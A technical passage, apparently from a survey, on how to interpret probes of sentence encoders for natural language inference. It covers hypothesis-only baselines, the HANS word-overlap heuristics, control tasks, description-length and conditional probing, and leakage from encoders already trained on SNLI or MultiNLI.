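ESIM's low score is harder to interpret. A random premise usually describes a different scene from the hypothesis, and a model that compares the sentences will detect the mismatch, which may outweigh any clue in the hypothesis. Real pairs have no such mismatch, so the 40.5% score may underestimate how much ESIM relies on clues in them.

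Gururangan and colleagues kept the real premises and instead split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three NLI models they tested, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. A probe that used exactly the same clues as the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard example wrong, so a good score on the hard part is evidence that the probe uses something else as well.

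### Word overlap and HANS

The probe could also be relying on another shortcut, word overlap. A hypothesis that repeats words from the premise is more likely to be entailed, and a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect this because it isn't given the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three versions of the shortcut and introduces HANS, a test set on which all three fail.

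| Shortcut | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

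Training on MultiNLI rarely penalizes these shortcuts. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can treat those pairs as a separate case.

HANS has 30,000 examples, half of them entailments, generated from 30 sentence templates. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, labelled nearly all of the entailments correctly but did far worse than chance on the rest. BERT's accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. Experts scored 97%. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels.

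BERT's failure on HANS came largely from its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT did very well on HANS without doing worse on MultiNLI. A probe trained on MultiNLI alone can likewise reduce its training loss by relying on word overlap between the two sentences. Joint encoding makes this easy because attention can match identical words across them.

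### When the classifier fails but the vectors separate

A poor HANS score shows that a classifier uses shortcuts, but its input vector may contain better information. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, fine-tuned three encoders on MultiNLI, froze them, and trained a new linear probe on the last-layer classification token for each of several test sets. They repeated this with randomly shuffled labels. The table gives accuracy for BERT.

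| Test set | Original classifier (%) | New linear probe (%) | Probe, shuffled labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| Irrelevant negation added | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |

The original classifier scored only 32.4% on the non-entailment half of HANS, yet a linear boundary separates the two labels almost perfectly. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder captures the relevant information but the classifier's boundaries are in the wrong place for unfamiliar data. Two of their BERT models, which differed only in random seed, scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS, but new probes reached about 95% on both.

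The result is weaker evidence of knowledge about entailment than it looks. Every HANS template has one fixed label, so a new probe can succeed by recognising templates, for instance from the word "if". Shuffling the labels of individual examples doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between template and label. No probe can predict random labels on unseen examples better than chance, which is about 33% for MultiNLI's three nearly balanced labels. The 48% score with shuffled labels therefore suggests that the researchers tested the probes on the same examples they had trained them on.

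Two further results favour Delbari and Pilehvar's reading. The HANS labels became easier to separate as BERT trained on more of MultiNLI, but recognising templates shouldn't require NLI training. And when they fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, a probe on PAWS, a test set with misleading word overlap, reached only 61.4%, against 57.2% with shuffled labels. So a probe doesn't always separate labels well, although PAWS, unlike HANS, isn't built from a few fixed templates.

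Holding out whole templates would be a more direct test. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this for moral judgements in decoder models, training a probe on three types of sentence construction and testing it on a fourth that shares almost none of the telltale words. It also compares each probe with a "lexical floor", the accuracy of a classifier given only which words are present. The floor was 63% on pairs written so that no single word would determine the answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

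### Control tasks and selectivity

Template recognition is one example of a probe learning something other than the intended property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a general way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they draw a random tag C(v) for every word v in the vocabulary and give that tag to each occurrence of the word:

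f(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

These tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise which word goes with which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of the recurrent encoder ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

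Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained language model as its probe, which reached 74.48% on random tags, and the paper disputes the assumption that such a score comes from the probe alone. A vector that clearly identifies its word makes random tags easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this objection. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy on real tags than the first but higher selectivity, perhaps because word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

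Their control task doesn't carry over directly to NLI because sentence pairs, unlike words, hardly ever recur. A probe can learn a word's random tag in training and apply it when the word reappears in testing. If every sentence pair had its own random label, any probe would score at chance on unseen pairs, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines control tasks only as assigning random labels to inputs and omits the requirement that inputs recur.

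An NLI control therefore has to attach labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem for vectors from a decoder's written reasoning. One of its controls assigns a random label to each position in the reasoning, so all vectors at that position share it. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, to test whether the probe detects anything beyond position. For NLI, a researcher could give each HANS template a random label, or shuffle the real labels among pairs whose hypotheses contain "nobody". After that shuffle, "nobody" still predicts contradiction but the premise no longer helps, so any drop in accuracy reflects information beyond the clue word.

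### Untrained encoders

Jawahar and colleagues' comparison with an untrained encoder, one with random weights, measures what pretraining contributes:

Perf(trained vectors) − Perf(untrained vectors)

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made the same comparison with ELMo, keeping the trained word vectors and replacing all the weights above them with random matrices. Part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%.

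For NLI, comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one controls for only some of the dataset's label clues. Random attention carries traces of "nobody" to the classification token, so an untrained encoder may score above chance. But pretraining may give "nobody", "no one" and "never" similar vectors, which makes the clue easier for the probe to use. The trained encoder would then beat the untrained one without representing any relation between the sentences.

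### Description length

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy is the wrong measure because it ignores how hard the probe had to work. They instead calculate how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In their online code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end:

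L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

Here pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples. If the probe learned nothing, MultiNLI's 392,702 training labels would take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each, or about 622,000 bits in total.

They also use a variational code, which counts the cost of the probe's weights directly:

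L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term measures how far the trained distribution over weights, β, is from an agreed starting distribution, α. The second is the code length of the labels yᵢ given the vectors xᵢ and those weights.

On ELMo's input vectors, the probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was much shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits, compared with 302,000). Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also separates trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy does. At the first layer, part-of-speech accuracy differed by about two points between the trained and untrained ELMo, while the code was 192,000 bits long with the trained encoder and 294,000 with the untrained one.

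Sentence-level probes are also sensitive to such settings. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) compared seven sentence encoders using four types of classifier and training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 examples. The correlation between the encoders' scores at different training sizes averaged above 0.8 for three of the classifiers but only 0.6 for naive Bayes, with a low of about 0.2 for one pair of sizes. A ranking of encoders in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

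Measuring description length doesn't solve the problem of label clues. A probe needs few examples to learn the simple rule that the word "nobody" in the hypothesis signals contradiction, so the rule shortens the code. A short code for NLI labels must therefore still be compared with the code a probe produces from the hypothesis alone.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a vector R,

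I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and H(T | R) is what remains once the vector is known. A probe q can't have a lower expected cross-entropy than H(T | R), so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the information in the vector, while a deliberately weak one only underestimates it. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a vector encoding the answer.

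The argument is valid, but it has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out. An encoder can't add information to its input, so BERT's vectors contain no more information about the label than the sentences do. If every sentence pair has its own distinct classification-token vector, that vector contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentences, even in an untrained encoder. With unlimited data and computation, the best possible probe would therefore score the same on every such encoder. Peters and colleagues found that ESIM on top of a frozen BERT matched fine-tuning, which shows how a strong probe can hide what the encoder contributed.

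Hewitt and colleagues, who developed conditional probing, compare this to encryption. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but the readable one is far more useful. They therefore measure only the information that a chosen family V of probes, such as linear ones, can use:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Each H_V is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach. This measure is better for testing whether an encoder has already compared two sentences, since an unrestricted probe could make the comparison itself. Pimentel and colleagues' advice still applies within the family, because a badly trained linear probe will give too low an estimate of what a linear probe could extract.

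Their paper also suggests how to handle label clues. They define the gain over a baseline as I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)), where the function c discards part of the information in R. In their experiments, c keeps only the identity of the word, and for part of speech, BERT had an estimated gain over this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For NLI, c could discard the premise.

### Subtracting what the hypothesis explains

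Suppose that three results on a balanced three-label dataset look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Input to the linear probe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 33 |
| Classification token, encoder reads only the hypothesis | 55 |
| Classification token, encoder reads premise and hypothesis | 62 |

The full probe scores 29 points above chance, but a probe without the premise still scores 22 points above chance. Those 22 points can't be evidence that the encoder relates the two sentences, because the encoder saw only one of them. Only the remaining seven points depend on the premise, so only they could be evidence of that.

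Seven is an approximation, because the two probes may succeed on different examples. Out of 1,000 pairs, the hypothesis-only probe gets 550 right and the full probe 620, so the number that only the full probe gets right could be anywhere from 70 to 450. Saxon and colleagues found such a case in the third round of ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool NLI models. A model trained on pairs scored 49.8% and a hypothesis-only model 48.1%, but both were right on only about 27% of the examples. The pair model alone was therefore right on roughly 23% of the examples, although the two scores differed by only 1.7 points.

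The full probe may also have lost some of the clues, because the classification token may store less about the exact wording of the hypothesis when the encoder processes both sentences. If losing clues lowers the probe's score by three points and information about the relation raises it by ten, the full probe will score only seven points above the hypothesis-only probe.

Conditional probing corrects for this by giving both probes the hypothesis-only vector, just as Hewitt and colleagues gave both of theirs the layer-0 vector. Let b be the classification token's vector when the encoder reads the hypothesis alone, and h its vector for the pair. The contribution of h is

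Perf([b; h]) − Perf([b; 0]).

With BERT-base, each probe has 1,536 inputs and, for three labels, 4,611 parameters. In the invented example, if the probe on [b; h] scores 65%, the pair's vector adds ten percentage points to what b already provides.

Accuracy also ignores changes in confidence that don't alter the top answer. Hewitt and colleagues' theory therefore uses cross-entropy:

I_V(h → T | b) = H_V(T | b) − H_V(T | b, h)

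If the loss is 1.30 bits with b alone and 1.16 bits with both vectors (again invented), h adds 0.14 bits per pair. This figure leaves out any information about the relation that h shares with b. The hypothesis "nobody is singing" already suggests contradiction, so h adds little even if the encoder correctly compares it with the premise.

The gain can also be too high, because word overlap depends on the premise and any accuracy it adds is included in the ten points. A stricter baseline adds two features to b in both probes: the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, and whether they occur there in the same order.

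## Encoders already trained on entailment data

A hypothesis-only baseline corrects for clues in the dataset, but not for what the encoder learned before probing. Researchers usually run an NLI probe to find out what information an encoder's vectors contain after general pretraining, such as predicting hidden words. Some encoders have also been trained on SNLI or MultiNLI, and a high probe score for one of these encoders may only show that this training worked. Entailment leakage occurs when NLI examples, or the NLI task itself, in an encoder's earlier training raise its score on a later NLI probe.

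Earlier training on entailment data can greatly raise probe scores on the classification token. The classification head on frozen BERT-base in *AdapterFusion* scored 54.6% on MultiNLI, while Delbari and Pilehvar's linear probe on a BERT already fine-tuned on that dataset scored 82.4%. The set-ups differ, and the higher score may have been measured on examples the probe was trained on. Still, the 28-point gap is almost as large as the gap between the frozen head and full fine-tuning. A researcher who thought the fine-tuned model had only been pretrained would wrongly conclude that pretraining alone makes entailment easy to read from the token.

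### Four grades of leakage

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on MultiNLI's training pairs and tests it on the development pairs. The encoder's earlier training may have overlapped with this experiment to different degrees:

| Earlier training included | What the encoder may have learned |
|---|---|
| the test pairs, with their labels | the answers to those pairs |
| MultiNLI's training pairs | the task, plus the topics and label clues of this dataset |
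| another NLI dataset, such as SNLI | the task, plus any clues the two datasets share |
| a related task, such as paraphrase detection | how to compare the meanings of two sentences |

If the encoder was trained on the test pairs, its score can't be used to distinguish memory from ability. Such training can happen by accident when the pretraining text comes from a web crawl that contains a copy of the dataset.

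Training on the same dataset's training pairs breaks no rule of machine learning, because the test pairs remain unseen. The probe's score is then a fair measure of how well the encoder handles MultiNLI, but it no longer measures what pretraining contributed. For a linear probe, this can be shown exactly. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's weights θ and a linear classifier (V, c) together to reduce a loss L. Suppose it ends at θ\*, V\* and c\*. The researcher discards the classifier, freezes the encoder and trains a new probe on the same pairs. The lowest loss this probe can reach satisfies

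min L(θ\*, V, c) ≤ L(θ\*, V\*, c\*),

where the minimum is over V and c, because the discarded classifier is one of the probes it could become. A well-trained probe that reads the same vector as the discarded classifier will therefore fit the training pairs at least as well. Its test accuracy should also be close to the fine-tuned model's, and Delbari and Pilehvar's probe came within two points of it.

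An encoder trained on a different NLI dataset from the probe's has still learned to separate the three labels, but on different text. A new probe on Delbari and Pilehvar's MultiNLI-trained BERT reached 87.4% on SICK, compared with 76.3% for the head on plain BERT in *AdapterFusion*. The same cautions apply to this comparison, but it suggests that changing the dataset removes only part of the leakage.

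Training on a related task has the least predictable effect, since the task may share much or little with NLI. Even BERT's next-sentence prediction somewhat resembles NLI, so general pretraining is not clearly distinct from training on a related task.

### How entailment became a training task

Researchers began training sentence encoders on NLI because the resulting vectors worked well for other tasks. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained the recurrent encoder now known as InferSent on SNLI and used its vectors for 12 other tasks. They argued that NLI forces an encoder to capture the meaning of a sentence. Their encoder trained in less than a day on 570,000 sentence pairs and beat SkipThought on most tasks, although the best SkipThought model had trained for a month on 64 million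 sentences.

One of the 12 tasks was SICK-E, which is itself an NLI dataset. Conneau and colleagues compared several ways of training the same encoder, always using the same pretrained word vectors. STS14 is a set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity, and the score is the correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarity of the sentence vectors.

| Training of the recurrent encoder | SICK-E accuracy (%) | STS14 correlation |
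|---|---|---|
| none (random weights) | 83.4 | 0.39 |
| film-review sentiment | 83.1 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 86.3 | 0.68 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 86.3 | 0.70 |

NLI training improved both the similarity score and entailment accuracy, whereas sentiment training improved only the similarity score. The gain of about three points on SICK-E therefore seems to depend on the training task, though the sentiment dataset was also smaller. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the result was good because their vectors "already contain the information learned from the in-domain task". That is useful in an application, but it is leakage in a probe meant to measure general pretraining.

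The encoder trained on film-review sentiment scored 86.0% on that dataset and 83.4% on another set of film reviews from the same source. The main table omits both figures to keep the comparison fair, but it includes the SNLI-trained encoder's result on SICK-E. The rule therefore excludes results from encoders trained on data from the same source, but allows results from encoders trained on the same task. This is reasonable for ranking sentence vectors by usefulness, but too lenient for probing what an encoder learned in pretraining.

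SentEval adopted this practice. Its table of transfer results lists InferSent at 86.3% on SICK-E and averaged word vectors, which had no NLI training, at 78.5%. Leakage explains only part of this roughly eight-point difference. The random-weight encoder scored 83.4%, about five points above averaged word vectors, which leaves about three points to attribute to NLI training.

During training, InferSent's classifier also received the same four-part input that Conneau and Kiela give their NLI probe, so training had already adapted InferSent's vectors to this way of comparing sentences.

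Other SNLI results show that an encoder can learn a dataset without becoming better in general. Conneau and colleagues compared seven architectures, one of which uses attention to select parts of the sentence. It scored 82.5% on SNLI, against 78.2% for an encoder that averages its vectors, but did one point worse on the transfer tasks. They suspect that it had specialised in the parts of a sentence that matter for SNLI. A probe tested on SNLI would rank the attention encoder higher, although the averaging encoder is better for most other uses.

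### From InferSent to Sentence-BERT

Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, applied the same idea to BERT and RoBERTa. They encoded the two sentences separately and reduced each to one vector, using the classification token, the mean or the maximum, with the mean as the default. They then trained the whole model on SNLI and MultiNLI, about a million pairs in total, with the classifier

softmax(W[u, v, |u − v|]).

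This classifier is a linear probe on separately encoded sentences. SentEval's probe receives the same three parts plus the product, so it can reproduce the original classifier by giving the product zero weight. The argument about discarded classifiers therefore applies to Sentence-BERT. A probe that uses SNLI or MultiNLI and the same readout can largely recover the classifier used to train the encoder.

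Reimers and Gurevych wanted vectors for search and clustering, where joint encoding is too slow. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million passes through BERT, or roughly 65 hours, while comparing stored vectors takes seconds. Across seven similarity datasets, they measured the average correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings, multiplied by 100:

| Sentence vector | Average correlation |
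|---|---|
| BERT, classification token | 29.19 |
| BERT, mean of tokens | 54.81 |
| averaged GloVe word vectors | 61.32 |
| InferSent | 65.01 |
| Sentence-BERT, base size | 74.89 |

The 20-point gain over BERT's mean vector was measured without a probe, so it can't come from a classifier trained on similarity labels. NLI training changed the vectors enough for plain cosine similarity to work. This is why the method appealed to people who needed sentence embeddings, and why an encoder sold as general-purpose may already have been trained on NLI. According to Reimers and Gurevych, the 2018 Universal Sentence Encoder was also trained on SNLI, along with unlabelled text.

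NLI training also helps a BERT that reads both sentences together. On STS-B, the standard similarity dataset, this model scored 84.30 after training on that dataset alone and 88.33 when it was first trained on NLI. Sentence-BERT gained much less, going from 84.67 to 85.35. The two tasks are therefore related closely enough that training on NLI can improve similarity scores.

Later models combined NLI with other data. *BURT* (2020) learned sentence vectors from NLI data and word and phrase vectors from paraphrases, so that one encoder could handle text of any length. An NLI probe of such a model could benefit from its training on both NLI and the related task of paraphrasing. *Comparison and Combination of Sentence Embeddings Derived from Different Supervision Signals* (2022) compares Sentence-BERT with DefSent, which was trained on definition sentences instead of NLI data. The term "sentence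 encoder" alone therefore doesn't show whether a model was trained on NLI.

### BERT before and after NLI training

Comparing a model with and without NLI training shows how much a published ranking could change. Ma and colleagues made this comparison with the mean token vector of three versions of BERT. On their relative scale, where 100 stands for the best model's result, the entailment scores were:

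| Version of BERT | Entailment score | Gain over plain BERT |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 88.8 | – |
| trained on MultiNLI | 92.0 | +3.2 |
| trained on SNLI | 97.5 | +8.7 |

If the best model's accuracy were 85%, these scores would correspond to accuracies of about 75%, 78% and 83%. Plain BERT led averaged GloVe vectors by only 0.6 points, while the SNLI-trained version led them by 9.3. BERT would appear to have a large advantage in a ranking that included only the SNLI-trained version, though almost none of that advantage came from pretraining.

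Ma and colleagues don't name the datasets in their entailment category. They took their sentence tasks from SentEval, whose only NLI datasets are SNLI and SICK-E, so the category probably contains one or both. If it contains both, the SNLI-trained BERT had already been trained on SNLI's training pairs, while the MultiNLI-trained BERT hadn't been trained on either dataset. That could explain why SNLI training helped 5.5 points more than MultiNLI training.

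SICK-E might itself favour SNLI training, since Conneau and colleagues describe it as an "out-domain version of SNLI". SNLI also has about 40% more training pairs than MultiNLI. The 5.5 points are therefore only a rough estimate of the gain from matching the dataset. The 3.2-point gain after MultiNLI training is a clearer sign of leakage through the task, because that version was not trained on either of SentEval's NLI datasets.

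### Leakage or better sentence vectors

Higher NLI scores after NLI training could also mean that the encoder has become better at representing sentences in general. In Ma and colleagues' study, the semantic similarity score rose from 82.2 to 97.6, a larger gain than on entailment. Plain BERT had more room to improve on similarity, but the gain was also proportionally larger. It closed 87% of the gap between plain BERT's score and 100, while SNLI training closed 78% of the gap on entailment.

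Memorised SNLI labels can't explain better similarity scores, so the encoder must have learned something that transfers. But scores on syntactic tasks fell, so the improvement wasn't general. NLI training seems to favour information that helps compare meanings over information about sentence structure. Conneau and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the similarity gains, which is that the training input includes the difference and product of the two sentence vectors. This may lead the encoder to place sentences so that the distance between them reflects how similar they are.

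Whether the gain counts as leakage depends on the question. A better ability to compare sentences is a real improvement for someone choosing an encoder, even if it came from NLI data. But a researcher studying pretraining can't attribute the gain to predicting hidden words, because it came from NLI training, whether the encoder learned to use label clues or to understand entailment.

These results use the mean vector, so they don't show how much NLI training would improve a probe's performance on the classification token. The effect could be larger if the NLI classifier used that token as input during training, since Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning can move existing information into it. Training the classifier on the mean vector doesn't train the classification token directly in this way.

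### When the probe itself learns NLI

The probe can also introduce NLI training. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019) tests how different kinds of pretraining affect a model's understanding of words such as "not", "some" and "without". Its nine tests contain 3,544 examples in total. In four tests, a classifier judges whether a sentence or sentence boundary is acceptable. The other five are NLI tests made by altering pairs from MultiNLI. For example, "Today there are more than 300,000" entails "Today there are not less than 300,000", and removing "not" reverses the judgement.

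To isolate the effect of pretraining, Kim and colleagues trained the same two-layer recurrent encoder on each of seven tasks, including language modelling, translation and MultiNLI, and then froze it. For the NLI tests, they used MultiNLI's training data to train a further model on the encoder's outputs. This model had attention between the words of the two sentences and its own recurrent layer. They did not train it on the tests themselves.

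Every encoder was paired with a probe that had learned NLI. The table gives accuracy for three of the encoders. BERT is listed separately because it was not frozen in this experiment.

| Test | Random weights (%) | Language modelling (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Fine-tuned BERT (%) | Human annotator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (NLI) | 55 | 53 | 59 | 65 | 80 |
| Spatial words (NLI) | 54 | 54 | 62 | 76 | 86 |
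| Quantifiers (NLI) | 62 | 60 | 65 | 78 | 87 |
| Prepositions (NLI) | 46 | 45 | 50 | 52 | 77 |
| Comparatives (NLI) | 48 | 55 | 53 | 74 | 85 |
| Question words | 51 | 67 | 55 | 50 | 86 |
| Articles | 59 | 72 | 61 | 52 | 86 |
| Conjunctions | 53 | 63 | 68 | 97 | 88 |
| Sentence boundaries | 51 | 71 | 62 | 90 | 82 |

On average, language modelling beat random weights by 14.8 points on the four acceptability tests but by only 0.4 on the five NLI tests. The NLI gain was probably small because the probe, which had its own attention and almost 400,000 training pairs, learned most of the task itself, not because language modelling taught the encoder almost nothing about function words. The acceptability probes had only about 400 training examples per test, so they depended more on the encoder.

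The scores on MultiNLI support this. With random weights, the encoder and probe reached 73.8% on the development set, compared with 75.6% after pretraining on MultiNLI and 72.6% after language modelling. A strong probe can therefore hide both leakage and the benefits of pretraining, because it learns the same task from the same data. A linear probe can't make up for missing information like this, so differences in the encoder's training should affect its scores more.

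Even with this probe, the encoder pretrained on MultiNLI scored highest of the seven on four of the five NLI tests. It beat the language-modelling encoder by an average of 4.4 points on the NLI tests but trailed it by 6.8 on acceptability. Which pretraining appears to teach function words best therefore depends on the format of the test. Familiarity with the task could explain the higher NLI scores, although NLI pretraining may also teach more about the particular words in those tests.

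Kim and colleagues favour the latter reading for negation. The MultiNLI-trained encoder and one with random weights both scored 65% on pairs altered with antonyms, but on pairs with an explicit "not", the trained encoder scored 53% against 43%. This advantage seems unlikely to come from simply associating "not" with contradiction, because the researchers generated all 16 combinations of negation in the premise and hypothesis. The encoder probably learned something useful about "not", but it learned this from NLI examples.

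Some of the differences are uncertain. The spatial-word test has 157 examples and the comparatives test has 89, so their standard errors are about four and five points respectively. Scores also typically varied by about one point across five sets of random encoder weights. The advantage of NLI pretraining on any single test is therefore weaker evidence than the pattern across all the tests.

For the NLI tests, Kim and colleagues used a BERT already fine-tuned on MultiNLI. For the acceptability tests, they fine-tuned all the weights of the original pretrained BERT on examples from those tests. None of these results comes from probing frozen BERT. The recurrent encoder pretrained on MultiNLI is the fairest comparison for BERT on the NLI tests because it also learned from that dataset. BERT's lead over it ranges from two points on prepositions to 21 on comparatives, and some of that lead may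 come from BERT's different architecture.

One of the acceptability results may also reflect leakage from a related task. BERT identified correct sentence boundaries 90% of the time, more often than a typical human annotator. Kim and colleagues speculate that next-sentence prediction helped, since it also trains BERT to judge two pieces of text together. If so, the result reflects the test's similarity to BERT's pretraining as well as BERT's general knowledge of sentences.

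### Effects on a probe unrelated to entailment

If NLI training raised every probe's score, a higher NLI score would be poor evidence of leakage. In *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022) partly test whether it does. Their probes predict whether a word refers to one of six basic kinds of thing, such as a biological object, a social role or a mental event. For example, "ventricle" in a sentence about the heart is a biological object.

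The study compared plain BERT-base and RoBERTa-large with versions fine-tuned on several datasets. One probe took as input the average vector for a word and its example sentence together. Another also took a proposed category and classified it as correct or incorrect, a format meant to resemble entailment. A third used only the word's own vector in its sentence. None used the classification token. The table gives the accuracy of the linear probes.

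| Probe | Guessing (%) | BERT (%) | BERT + MultiNLI (%) | BERT + SNLI (%) | RoBERTa (%) | RoBERTa + MultiNLI (%) | RoBERTa + SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sentence | 17 | 44 | 36 | 36 | 40 | 18 | 28 |
| Correct category? | 50 | 61 | 50 | 63 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| Word in context | 17 | 49 | 54 | 58 | 56 | 27 | 47 |

On the yes-or-no probe, BERT's accuracy rose slightly after training on SNLI but fell to chance after training on MultiNLI. On the probe of the word's own vector, training on either dataset raised BERT's score and lowered RoBERTa's. In these results, NLI training did not improve every probe, and a test format that resembles entailment brought no consistent benefit.

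BERT's gains on single words aren't specific to NLI either. Fine-tuning on MRPC (paraphrases) raised the score to 56%, and fine-tuning on QQP (duplicate questions) raised it to 55%. Any sentence-pair training appears to have a similar effect, so the increase after SNLI may not reflect knowledge gained from entailment.

Jullien and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made no significant difference. That is hard to reconcile with RoBERTa's fall from 56% to 27%, which is far larger than the noise from sampling test examples. But they report results for only one fine-tuned model per dataset, so the drop could be specific to that model. They also trained 50 probes of varying complexity for each model and reported the accuracy of the most selective one. The accuracies in the table may therefore come from probes of different complexity, which makes small changes especially hard to interpret.

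The paper describes all four fine-tuning datasets as NLI benchmarks, although MRPC and QQP have no entailment labels. An encoder described only as "trained on NLI" may therefore have learned a related task instead of entailment.

### Sentence encoders in broad comparisons

Leakage could affect comparisons of many models, including comparisons that aren't meant to test NLI training. The 25 models that Batra and colleagues probed include four with further training on sentence-level objectives: BGE, a sentence-encoder version of MPNet, Sentence-T5 and Instructor. If that training included NLI data, comparing these models with plain encoders on SNLI or MultiNLI would be unfair.

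The late peaks that the study reports for entailment can't come from sentence encoders already trained on it, because the published counts show that the NLI runs used only plain encoders. SNLI and MultiNLI each have 48 runs, which matches 12 plain encoders with two readouts and two types of probe. The counts for the other experiments rule out any other split, so the study's six sentence-pair runs with sentence encoders must use the paraphrase or duplicate-question datasets. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model in the study, has no sentence-pair runs.

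Plain encoders can still differ in how closely their pretraining resembles a sentence-pair task. Batra and colleagues label one of the 12, ERNIE 2.0, as having "continual multi-task pretraining". The label doesn't identify the tasks, so we can't tell from it whether there was leakage.

The sentence encoders also account for 16 similarity runs and the six runs on paraphrases and duplicate questions, and these results need more careful interpretation. The Sentence-BERT results show that training on NLI data can greatly improve similarity scores, and training on paraphrase data could affect them even more directly. Batra and colleagues group these encoders by training objective, such as contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. Readers also need to know which datasets each encoder was trained on to judge whether a test is independent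 of that training.

### Controls for leakage

The cleanest design compares two encoders that differ only in NLI training. Both start from the same architecture and pretrained weights, and the researcher applies the same probe to the same layer, using the same readout. The difference in score gives the total effect of NLI training on this probe, including dataset clues, knowledge of the task and any general improvement.

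Adding a copy trained on a different task helps separate these effects. The comparison becomes

Acc(NLI-trained) − Acc(trained on another task).

In Conneau and colleagues' experiment, the difference is 86.3 − 83.1 = 3.2 points on SICK-E, with sentiment as the other task. Ideally, the two training sets would be equally large and the researcher would repeat the training with several random seeds. Using a paraphrase dataset for the other task could teach some of the same skills as NLI and make the difference too small. Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) compared 19 pretraining tasks, both as alternatives to language modelling and as additions to it. Such a broad comparison can show whether a gain is specific to NLI or common to many tasks.

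Testing an NLI-trained encoder on an NLI dataset it hasn't seen can help show how much its advantage depends on the training dataset, but it can't isolate the effect of general pretraining. In an invented example, an encoder trained on SNLI beats its plain version by 25 points on SNLI and by 10 on a new dataset with very different text and annotation methods. If the two datasets are similarly difficult, the extra 15 points would suggest dependence on SNLI's particular features. The remaining 10 could come from training on the task itself.

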